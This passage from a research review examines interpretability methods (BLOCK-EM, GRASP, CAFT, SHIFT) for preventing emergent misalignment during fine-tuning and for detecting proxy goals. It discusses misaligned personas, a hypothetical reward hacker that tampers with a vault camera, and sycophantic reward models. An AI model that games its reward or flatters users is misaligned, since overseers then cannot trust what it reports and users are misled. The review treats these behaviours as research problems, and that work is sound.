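This supports incomplete coverage, but less strongly than it appears. In the paper's other tests, larger sets reduced misalignment regardless of where the features came from, so the improvement could come from penalising five times as many features. A fairer control would use 100 features from the original search alone. The 14-point score also includes the features' ability to induce misalignment in the *base* model, which they could have had all along.

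Other work gives independent reasons to expect that the penalised features miss some of the misalignment. In a synthetic experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the subspace of a multidimensional concept, but no single feature matched the concept. Nadaf's persona subspace could raise misaligned answers in an untouched model from 0% to 45.4%, yet removing it from a fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. A set of directions can therefore pass an induction test without carrying all of the behaviour. Some of the signal may also be in the SAE's error term, which BLOCK-EM does not penalise.

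The tests also do not rule out that the 20 features became active again during the longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that they did not, because the penalty stayed near zero throughout. But the penalty measures those features only on answers in the training data, so they might have become active on the general prompts where the misalignment appeared. Measuring their activations on those prompts would show whether they did.

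### Whether the features drifted

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider feature drift unlikely to be the main cause. They cite earlier work in which SAEs usually transferred from a base model to its chat version. They also checked that the SAE reconstructed layer-20 activations well throughout the longer training.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence on this point. If an SAE has one feature along each axis of a plane and fine-tuning moves an activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the SAE reconstructs both perfectly, even though the first feature has gone from fully active to inactive. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a general version of this argument for SAEs that themselves change, noting that rotating all of an SAE's directions within the space they span can leave its reconstructions identical while changing every feature. BLOCK-EM's SAE is frozen, so its directions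 cannot rotate, but its reconstruction error still measures how well the features together reconstruct an activation, not what each feature represents.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the original CLIP "effectively collapses" when applied to a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Penalising changes in the activations kept the SAE's reconstruction error low, but the overlap between the features used before and after fine-tuning was only 0.67.

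In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (May 2026) directly measured how fine-tuning changes a language model. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the same test texts through the model before and after. He then used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, to compare the raw activations before and after fine-tuning, and did the same for the activations of features in a frozen SAE.

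| Fine-tuning task | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 | Raw activations, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 0.960 |
| Mathematics | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.968 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 | 0.980 |
| Calling software tools | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.976 |

Raw activations can stay similar while their features change a lot, because a large constant component may dominate the cosine similarity. For example, the vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the SAE treats the 10 as part of its constant offset, the remaining features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.

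Chopra's results show that a frozen SAE's feature activations can change greatly after fine-tuning, which makes stable reconstruction a weaker reason to dismiss drift. But they do not show that drift caused misalignment to return in BLOCK-EM, because he measured how active the features were, and the drift explanation requires a change in what they represent. A model that learns a new task should use different features, and the first stage of BLOCK-EM's selection relies on such changes in activation.

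The experiments also differ in important ways. Chopra updated all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu used LoRA on a model with 8 billion. The changes in Gemma were largest at layer 22 of 26, which is much closer to the output than layer 20 of 32 in the larger model. At layer 13, halfway through Gemma, the similarity never fell below 0.83.

Other findings are mixed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of SAE features, which suggests most of them stay usable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that a model's internal representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so drift alone may not predict misalignment.

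A more direct test would be to steer the model whose misalignment had returned, using the original 20 features. If they could still induce and repair misalignment, they would have kept their role, and incomplete coverage would be the better explanation; if not, drift would be a serious candidate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not run this test, because they reused the features' scores from before the longer training. Incomplete coverage remains the most likely explanation, but their evidence against later layers is much stronger than their evidence against drift.

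### What the selection needs to know in advance

BLOCK-EM does not require a developer to interpret features, but the developer must already have a misaligned model to compare with the base model and prompts that reveal the misalignment. The 44 selection prompts serve much the same purpose as disambiguating data, because a model that only gives bad financial advice would respond to them differently from one that is generally malicious.

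A developer who did not know that narrow fine-tuning could cause broad misalignment would have had no reason to write those prompts. With SHIFT, someone reading the features could in principle notice an unexpected proxy, whereas BLOCK-EM can select only features that affect a fault the developer already tests for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' gradient method, GRASP, also starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model but does not need prompts that reveal the fault.

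Developers may need to select the features for a known fault only once per model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released their feature sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so someone fine-tuning that model can skip the selection. Training then needs only one extra pass through the frozen base model at each step. A developer using another model would have to find or train an SAE for it and repeat the selection.

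## Removing the correlation and keeping the concept

BLOCK-EM restrains harmful features without removing them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer a general argument for this approach. They argue that a model may have good uses for a concept such as malice, possibly in the task itself, and that the problem is the correlation fine-tuning adds. The training data pair the task with malice, so the model comes to rely on malice more than before. Ablation removes the concept along with the correlation, which may make the model worse at the task.

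GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), proposed in May 2026, is an alternative that doesn't use an SAE or require anyone to interpret features. The same paper compares GRASP with projecting directions out of the activations, which tests whether ablation removes too much.

The argument applies fully to a model whose activations are still ablated at inference, but less to CAFT, which ablates the concept only during fine-tuning.

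### How GRASP works

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, and record the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest direction in each of those changes.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again from the original, and train on the same data while subtracting that direction from every gradient.

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. *Singular value decomposition* writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one input direction $v$, writes one output direction $u$, and has a strength called its singular value. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the directions of the strongest part of $\Delta W$. In the third stage, each gradient $g$ for that matrix becomes

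$$g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top.$$

Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix with two inputs and two outputs by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where columns stand for inputs and rows for outputs. Call the first output malice and the second output skill at writing insecure code. The strongest part has $u_1 = v_1 = (1, 0)$ and a singular value of 3. In the second run, the projection changes a gradient as follows:

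$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training can no longer strengthen the link from the first input to malice, but it doesn't erase an existing link. If the original matrix turns the input $(1, 0)$ into $(2, 1)$, it still does so when the second run starts. Projecting malice out of the activations would change that output to $(0, 1)$.

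GRASP's projection blocks only the route from one input to one output, so the matrix can still learn to produce malice from the *second* input, as the 0.5 in the top row shows. An activation projection would have blocked the whole top row. Rerouting is therefore easier under GRASP, at least in principle.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues apply the projection to every matrix that LoRA trains, 448 of them in their largest model. They also checked that the optimiser, AdamW, did not bring the blocked direction back when it rescaled the gradients. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 196 such matrices, the change along the blocked direction averaged 0.718 of the size of the whole change after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP. These results show that the constraint held, but not whether the blocked direction was the proxy.

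### Why the strongest direction might be the proxy

The first stage uses no labels for the proxy, so something else has to connect it to the strongest direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient from training example $i$ into a proxy part and a task part, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$, and make three assumptions:

1. The proxy is consistent. Its part of the gradient always has the same input and output directions, $g_i^S = \alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$, and only the positive strength $\alpha_i$ varies between examples, with average $\bar\alpha$.
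2. The task is complex. Its part is an average $\mu_T$ plus random variation of typical size at most $\tau$, and $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ different directions. Insecure code, for example, includes database attacks, overflowing buffers and passwords left in the source.
3. The proxy is surprising. Its average strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than the overall size of $\mu_T$, and much larger than $\tau/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

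If these hold, and $\Delta W$ is proportional to the sum of the gradients, then

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right),$$

where $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\mu_T$. The left side is 1 when the strongest part of the update matches the proxy exactly and 0 when it misses completely. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one, which depends on how strong the proxy is and how widely the task is spread.

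A second small example shows how tight this is. Let the proxy again contribute 3 in the top left corner, and let the task contribute 1 in each of the two off-diagonal corners, so that

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F = \sqrt2$ and $r_T = 2$, so the theorem guarantees a match of at least 0.33. The strongest direction is $u_1 = v_1 \approx (0.96, 0.29)$, which gives a match of 0.92. Subtracting this direction from the proxy's gradient still leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.92^2}$, or about 40%, of the gradient's size, so a clean removal needs a match much closer to 1.

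According to a second theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the proxy part of later gradients, but at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task's average part. A task spread over 100 directions therefore loses little when training blocks one of them.

The argument for the third assumption splits the training loss into two terms, one for how improbable the task behaviour is under the model and one for how improbable the proxy is given the task. The coding model in the first experiment already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so it had less to learn about the task. It assigned a low probability to ordinary coding help coming from someone malicious, so that association should produce a large gradient.

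### When the proxy is not the most surprising part

The assumption fails if the original model already expects the proxy to accompany the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues concede this and give the example of an educational persona in material that the model already treats as educational. Such a proxy adds little to the update, and the theorem then establishes nothing about the strongest direction. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the broadly misaligned solution is more influential in the pretraining distribution than the narrow one. That makes malice familiar to the model, which is compatible with the assumption unless the model already linked malice with flawed code in particular.

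It also fails if the task is new to the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) starts from the claim that the strongest directions of a weight change encode key capabilities introduced in fine-tuning, and uses them for monitoring. *From Weights to Concepts* reports something similar in CLIP. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions of the weight change corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". Across datasets, a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the task. GRASP would have blocked the intended cue in these cases.

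The example of nurses and professors from the start would break the second assumption, because profession in that task is a single distinction, as gender is, and the two always agree. The strongest direction of an update would probably mix them, so blocking it would remove some of each. The weight change doesn't show which of two equally simple and consistent cues is the unintended one.

A third possibility is that the most consistent thing in the data is a shared format or tone, rather than the task or the proxy of interest. In the medical and political experiments below, the strongest part of the update accounted for 60% and 63% of its squared size, and its singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the next one. This is consistent with one coherent proxy and a scattered task, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend looking for such a gap before trusting the method. But a gap shows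 only that one part of the update dominates, not that this part is the proxy. LoRA may also cause some of the gap, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA adds new, dominant directions to a model's weight matrices, while full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to existing ones.

It is also uncertain whether malice has a single direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), in which removing one direction nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour and also worked on models fine-tuned with other datasets. But in the same paper, a minimal LoRA adapter trained to cause misalignment through a single direction learned one with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main direction. An appendix to the GRASP paper extends the theorem to a proxy with several directions, but the experiments block only one per matrix.

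The idea that surprise drives the learning has better support. Inoculation prompting makes the bad behaviour expected, and *Inoculation Prompting* reports that models trained this way keep the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. Nadaf found that such a framing weakened the push towards misalignment in the first training step, while a scrambled version of the same text had about a tenth of the effect. But he also found that a first step on ordinary chat pushed slightly more towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code did, which would be unexpected if malice dominated the gradient.

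### Insecure code

The first experiment used the 32-billion-parameter coding model. To test the unlabelled direction, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also projected gradients along a labelled direction, computed from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They asked each model eight general questions 100 times. The table shows their percentages converted to counts. The counts in the third column are upper limits because the percentages there exclude incoherent answers.

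| Training | Misaligned, coherent answers only | As a count out of 800 | Misaligned, all answers | As a count out of 800 | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 32 | 59.1% | 473 | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 5 | 1.0% | 8 | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 26 | 9.8% | 78 | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 86.2% |
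| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, misalignment had mostly returned after two epochs (passes through the training data), and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model found other directions for the persona. GRASP shows no such return after three epochs. The difference between 26 answers and none is far too large to be sampling noise, and the scores that include incoherent answers support the same conclusion.

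The training lengths don't match, though. The paper describes a comparison after one epoch but gives no GRASP result for it, and it gives no result for the labelled direction after three. At two epochs, the only length they share, GRASP had less misalignment, but the labelled direction had learned 7.4 points more of the task. The fairest comparison is between models that learned about the same amount, and there GRASP does much better. It had no misaligned answers at 92.3%, while the labelled direction had 26 at 93.6%.

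GRASP derives a separate direction for each matrix from that matrix's weight changes, while the labelled direction comes from activations. The two approaches therefore differ in more than their use of labels, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are unnecessary in general.

The evidence that GRASP beats CAFT is weaker. CAFT's figures come from its original paper, so the training length and grading may differ. Its best result amounts to only four misaligned answers in 800, and if the two methods were equally good, all four would come from the same method by chance about one time in eight. After two epochs, GRASP's task score falls between those of the two versions of CAFT (84.8% and 87.3%), so its whole advantage on the task comes from the third epoch. With more training, CAFT might also have improved on the task, or it might have lost its protection against misalignment.

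Even the length of the ordinary run is unclear. The paper gives it as 750 steps, or about two epochs of 6,000 examples, but with the stated batch settings (4 examples, accumulated 8 times), 750 steps would be four epochs.

Zero out of 800 is still a striking result. If the answers were independent, it would rule out a true rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But they come from only eight questions, none designed to look like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues describe models, trained with one inoculation prompt, that gave misaligned answers 2% of the time on plain questions and up to 13% of the time when some system prompts were added. A similar test of GRASP would be informative, since a model could have learned malice that depends on context.

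### Medical advice and political drift

The other two experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it for one epoch with each method, so the training lengths match. They also included the CAFT-style ablation described earlier and a version that ablates the same directions only at inference.

The medical task was to give subtly bad advice. A language model graded how closely answers to medical questions followed the instructions behind the training data (adherence). For the political test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,407 Reddit posts about finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, then measured drift on unrelated political topics. Scores for adherence and financial content range from 0 to 5.

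| Method | Medical: misaligned answers | As a count out of 800 | Medical: adherence | Political drift | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 22 | 2.28 | 0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 10 | 2.85 | 0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in use | 0.3% | 2 | 1.18 | 0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 4 | 2.28 | 0.061 | 0.99 |

On medical advice, GRASP clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning, reducing misaligned answers from about 22 to 4. Ablation during training gave ten misaligned answers, but two equally good methods would differ by that much nearly one time in five. Ablation during training also followed the task better, scoring 2.85 against GRASP's 2.28. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that GRASP beats all baselines in the trade-off between avoiding misalignment and following the task, but here each method is ahead on one of the two.

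The adherence scores also bear on the argument that motivated GRASP. If the model needed the concept for the task, ablating it during training should have lowered adherence. Adherence was instead higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. It fell only when the concept was ablated in use. Adherence then dropped to 1.18, and the model engaged with 33% of the medical questions and refused 65 of the 800 general ones. Nadaf's projection during training did eliminate the bad advice in a larger model, so the argument may hold in some cases. Whether it holds may depend on how much is removed. Nadaf removed four dimensions, while the ablation here removed one direction at each of ten layers.

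GRASP might do better than the activation methods because it works on gradients, or because it intervenes in more places. It acted on all 196 trained matrices, with a direction for each, while the activation methods acted on ten of the model's 28 layers, chosen with the help of a small labelled set.

The political result is harder to interpret. The paper's table labels the underlying score as the probability of a right-leaning answer, but the grading rule in its appendix gives a right-leaning answer 1, a left-leaning one 0, and a neutral or mixed one 0.5. The average after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.473, so left-leaning answers still outnumbered right-leaning ones, and some of the drift may be left-leaning answers turning neutral. But some of the drift was plainly partisan. When asked to continue a sentence about the proper role of government, the ordinary fine-tuned model brought up legislators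 forcing Americans into socialism, and GRASP's version did not.

GRASP averaged 0.397 and ablation at inference averaged 0.416, where lower is better. With 600 answers, this gap of 0.019 is about the size of the sampling error. GRASP's lead over ablation during training, which averaged 0.459, is more convincing.

All the fine-tuned models gave worse financial answers than the original, which scored 1.69 for content. GRASP recovered about a quarter of that loss, but a developer who wanted good financial advice would have done best not to fine-tune on these posts. The proxy may also have been the posts' casual style rather than their political slant. Only 70% of the posts leaned right, whereas all of them came from Reddit, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues connect the poor content scores with the casual style. If the strongest direction was mainly that style, blocking it would improve content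 and also reduce whatever political drift came with the style.

### Whether GRASP blocks the proxy or just slows learning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the strongest direction encodes the persona, because blocking it removed misalignment and preserved task performance. If it had encoded the task, they reason, performance would have collapsed. But the model could have relearned the task through other directions, which would be easy if, as they assume, the task is spread over many of them. Blocking the largest part of an update may also weaken fine-tuning in general. GRASP needed a third epoch to come close to ordinary performance on insecure code, and on the Reddit posts it moved both scores back towards those of the original model.

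A control would help settle this, such as projecting out the second-strongest direction, or a random one, and training until the model reaches the same task score. None of the three experiments includes such a control or early stopping, the simpler remedy that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Early stopping takes one training run, while GRASP takes two.

In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model, keeping his persona subspace out of the gradients did not change misalignment, and only 0.3% of a finished update lay in that subspace. GRASP blocks the largest part of the update by construction, so the two methods can't be removing the same thing. Nadaf found that fine-tuning writes malice through other weight directions, about which the directions read from activations reveal little, so he does not conclude that malice is a negligible part of the update. GRASP's directions come from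 the weights and might capture those other directions, but neither paper measures the overlap.

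## From proxy cues to proxy goals

A developer could expose the proxies discussed so far with the right test, such as a biography of a male nurse or a question unrelated to code. Alignment researchers also worry about a proxy that every available test might miss. Because overseers can reward only what they see, a model that does what they want and a model that does what looks good to them may behave identically during training and differ only in their internals.

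Marks set out this argument in a 2024 post. In his example, developers train an AI system to guard a diamond and judge it by whether the diamond stays visible on the vault's camera. One model could score perfectly by preventing theft, and another by tampering with the camera. Marks calls the second model a sycophantic reward hacker. He puts the existential risk from such models at 5% to 10%, though he doesn't claim that any have appeared.

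A reward model shows how a proxy cue can turn into a proxy goal. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to give each response a score $R$, and developers then train a chat model to produce responses that score highly. The usual assumption is that people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_w)-R(y_l))}}.$$

Suppose $R = w_c c + w_a a$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct response and $a$ is 1 for one that agrees with the user. In every training pair, the preferred response is both correct and agreeable and the rejected one is neither, so the training loss depends only on the sum $w_c + w_a$. Weights of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ both give the preferred response a probability of 95%. But if a correct response contradicts the user and a wrong one agrees, the weights $(2, 1)$ give the higher reward to the correct response and $(1, 2)$ give it to the agreeable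 one. A chat model trained with the weights $(1, 2)$ would learn to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks simplified the problem to classifiers, for which "the same behaviour" can be defined exactly. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are *behaviourally identical* on a distribution $D_a$ if $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every input $x$ drawn from $D_a$. $D_a$ is the ambiguous part of a wider distribution $D$ that covers the whole task, and one of the classifiers is more accurate on $D$. An investigator must identify the more accurate classifier using both classifiers' activations but no labelled example on which they disagree.

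| Task | What the intended classifier tracks | What the proxy classifier tracks | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Profession | Gender | Male professors and female nurses |
| Factual statements | Truth, as judged by a model smarter than any human | What smart humans believe | Statements that people can check |
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is there | Whether the camera shows it | Cases where the camera is accurate |

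In the strict version of the problem, which Marks calls "hard", the investigator has no task inputs from outside $D_a$. The relaxed version allows such inputs, but without labels. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, which is an example of the relaxed version. Marks would rather see progress on the strict version, because developers may not have many inputs from outside $D_a$.

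Marks and colleagues attempted the strict version in their SHIFT experiment on the biographies. To compare two classifiers, an investigator would find the features that each uses on the ambiguous data, inspect them, and choose the classifier with fewer suspicious ones. Marks and colleagues had no good classifier to compare theirs with, which Marks expects made the task harder.

Marks concedes that real models will rarely behave identically on every input, so in practice the assumption is about how well people can judge outputs. A commenter distinguishes two ways this judgement can fail. People may be unable to tell whether the actions they see are good, or the actions may be fine now but bad later, in a new situation or a rare case.

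Marks is mainly concerned with bad actions that people fail to notice. Features can help people detect these actions even if they aren't conclusive on their own. If a model seems to be processing information about a camera in a suspicious way, a person can examine that episode closely and may find that the model tampered with the camera.

### Whether a general text corpus supplies hidden data

Another commenter questioned whether SHIFT had solved the strict version. Marks and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs and interpreted the features on the Pile, a large general text corpus. The commenter guessed that the Pile contains texts on which the biased and unbiased classifiers would disagree, such as passages about male nurses. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so these passages might be the main reason the interpretations were right. SHIFT would then be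 closer to the relaxed version, or somewhere between the two if the Pile contains no task inputs but still provides more information than the ambiguous set.

Marks is fairly sure this is wrong. He strongly expects he could have interpreted the features about as well using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. For example, some features are active only on female pronouns, which someone inspecting them would notice. With only those biographies, he couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that far-fetched. He accepts that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour, but sees no fundamental reason why disambiguating data would be necessary.

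Marks's rules allow the corpus. Even the strict version permits any unlabelled text a developer has, including pretraining data, as long as it contains no task inputs from outside $D_a$. The commenter questions whether the corpus still supplied the missing information.

Marks is probably right about the biographies. Each biography's gender and profession always agree, but different words usually indicate them. A feature active on "she" therefore looks different from one active on "RN", even if every nurse's biography contains both.

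This doesn't help if the same text has both properties. On statements that people can check, a feature for "true" and one for "true according to smart humans" would be active in the same places. To tell them apart, an inspector would need either texts where they differ, which could amount to disambiguating data, or a prior belief about which interpretation is far-fetched.

Marks's reply also covers only interpreting the features, although the commenter had mentioned training the SAE as well. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies might merge gender and profession, since small SAEs can merge concepts that occur together. Repeating the experiment using only ambiguous data to train the SAE and interpret its features would show how much the corpus contributed. Neither Marks nor the commenter reports such a test.

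### What the argument assumes

To extend SHIFT from the biographies to a model's goals, one has to assume that:

1. the model represents the intended goal and the proxy goal separately;
2. the SAE's features capture the proxy;
3. a person can recognise those features as a proxy;
4. ablation removes the proxy completely;
5. the model then adopts the intended goal and not a third one.

### Whether the model represents the goals separately

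If the two goals agree on all the training data, training doesn't push the model to distinguish them. The model might use a single concept of "a good answer" for both. Nadaf's suggestion about reckless advice raises a similar problem, because the intended behaviour would be an instance of the proxy.

One reply is that a language model may already have learned both concepts from general text. There is some evidence that models keep such distinctions. Researchers who trained language models to give false answers in certain contexts found that probes for truth still worked in those contexts, at least in the middle layers, so the models represented one answer as true while giving another.

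Probes can also detect sycophancy inside models, though not always as one concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. Each probe had an AUC above 0.90 on its own kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the other kind, the scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B-IT, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ablating one kind of sycophancy in Llama might therefore leave much of the other intact.

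These probes don't show that a model's goal is approval, because an honest model may also need to recognise flattery to avoid it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between representing a concept and relying on it for a decision. SHIFT partly accounts for this distinction because it ranks features by how much the classifier's output depends on them.

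### Whether features capture the proxy

Marks assumes for the sake of argument that SAEs capture all the important parts of a model's processing, but thinks this is unrealistic. Recent work on reward models supports his doubt. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B to six reward models built from the Llama 3.1 8B models. The SAEs reconstructed activations well in layers 0 to 9, but reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude in later layers.

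Sun and colleagues looked for features that respond to text formatting and found them mostly in layers 1 to 3. An abstract concept such as "what this user wants to hear" probably forms in later layers, where these SAEs are unreliable. Developers could avoid the mismatch by training SAEs on the reward model itself. Riggs and Brinkmann did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, partly to check that the model didn't reward deception or sycophancy.

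An ordinary SAE may not have a single feature that captures a proxy well. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained one on reward-model activations and looked for the feature that best matched each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The average correlation between feature and attribute was only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when training used measured attributes and controlled rewrites to assign a feature to each attribute. However, SHIFT doesn't need one feature to capture the whole proxy, since it can ablate many. On Pythia it ablated 55 features.

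### Whether a person would recognise the proxy

Marks expects SHIFT to fail at this step on the factual statements. An inspector would have to distinguish features for "true" from features for "true according to smart humans", which may be as hard as distinguishing the two classifiers. A feature's inputs and outputs are also another kind of behavioural evidence, and the purpose of looking inside the model was to avoid relying on such evidence.

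Descriptions of features can be poor even when researchers know what they are looking for. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) selected SAE features associated with sycophancy and rated some of their automatically generated descriptions inadequate. Someone relying on those descriptions could easily keep the features instead of ablating them.

Marks suggests interpreting features by how they interact with other features, as well as by their inputs and outputs. Another suggestion is to choose problems where the proxy is easier to recognise. In the vault example, the bad classifier's output always depends on the camera, which should be a visible warning sign. But a good guard might also use the camera to spot thieves, so the inspector would need to know how the model uses it. For the factual statements, a commenter suggested looking for a feature that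 estimates how smart the questioner is. If the model used this feature to decide what answer to give, rather than how to phrase it, that would be suspicious.

The biography results are weak evidence that people can recognise a proxy goal. Marks calls the interpretation in that task trivial, and deleting words worked about as well as ablating features. Measurement tampering may be a better case for interpretability if the proxy is hard to find in the model's behaviour but easy to recognise in its features.

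An inspector who recognises a proxy goal also has to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour. Such evidence could be enough if the suspicious reasoning also predicted what the model does. Marks and colleagues could check this with the balanced test set, but an investigator facing the strict version has no such check. The best reply is that the investigator can use a suspicious feature to work out which behaviour to look for.

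### Whether removal has to be complete

Ablation can leave traces of a concept, and further training can reroute a blocked behaviour through them. Fel and colleagues describe traces that linear probes can't detect. After they removed a concept in image models by projection or by LEACE, a method for erasing linearly readable information, a quadratic classifier could still sometimes recover the concept.

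For example, suppose two activations are equally likely to be $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ for women, and equally likely to be $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ for men. The average is zero for both groups, and no linear classifier can separate them. But the product of the two activations is $1$ for every woman and $-1$ for every man, so a later nonlinear layer could recover gender.

Complete removal may not be necessary, however. SHIFT probably only had to make gender weaker than profession in the activations that reached the linear head. Fel and colleagues leave the concept in place and penalise the model for relying on it. If $z$ is the activation and $v$ is the concept's direction, the penalty is

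$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big],$$

where $\nu$ measures how much changes along $v$ affect the model's score. Training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda\omega$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier reward-model example, if $\nu$ is the slope of the score along the agreement direction, the penalty is $w_a^2$. The weights $(2, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ all have the same training loss, but their penalties are 1, 4 and 0. The penalty favours $(3, 0)$, which rewards correctness alone, and the model can still represent whether a response agrees with the user. Keeping that representation answers a commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, who objected that removing a concept makes a model unable to detect the problem its developers care about.

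Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always agreed in training. Worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling in three training regimes. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, they automatically identified spurious concepts among an SAE's features and also reached the ceiling. These results are good evidence that an internal constraint can determine which cue a model uses when the labels fit both. But the developer still has to supply a direction for the proxy, so the penalty can't correct a proxy goal that nobody can identify.

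### Whether a third goal could take over

Removing one proxy doesn't stop a model from learning any of the other rules that fit the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, so correcting one can shift training pressure onto another. If developers correct a preference for long answers, the most likely replacements are sycophancy and a confident tone.

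A correction can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Several of these models penalised long answers instead, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

On the biographies, the corrected classifier was about as accurate as the oracle, so it had not come to rely much on a third cue. But retraining there changed only a linear head, whereas further training can change a chat model's internal representations, and there are many more rules the model could learn.

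Developers could inspect the corrected model again and remove any new proxy they find. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that correcting several cues at once helps. A single correction raised accuracy on a difficult reward-model benchmark by an average of 6.2 points across five models, and a combination of corrections raised it by 8.3. But they chose the corrections from a fixed list of attributes. A third goal that nobody has listed could remain after every round of inspection and correction, and the strict version has no balanced test set that would reveal it.

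### Sycophancy and correctness in reward models

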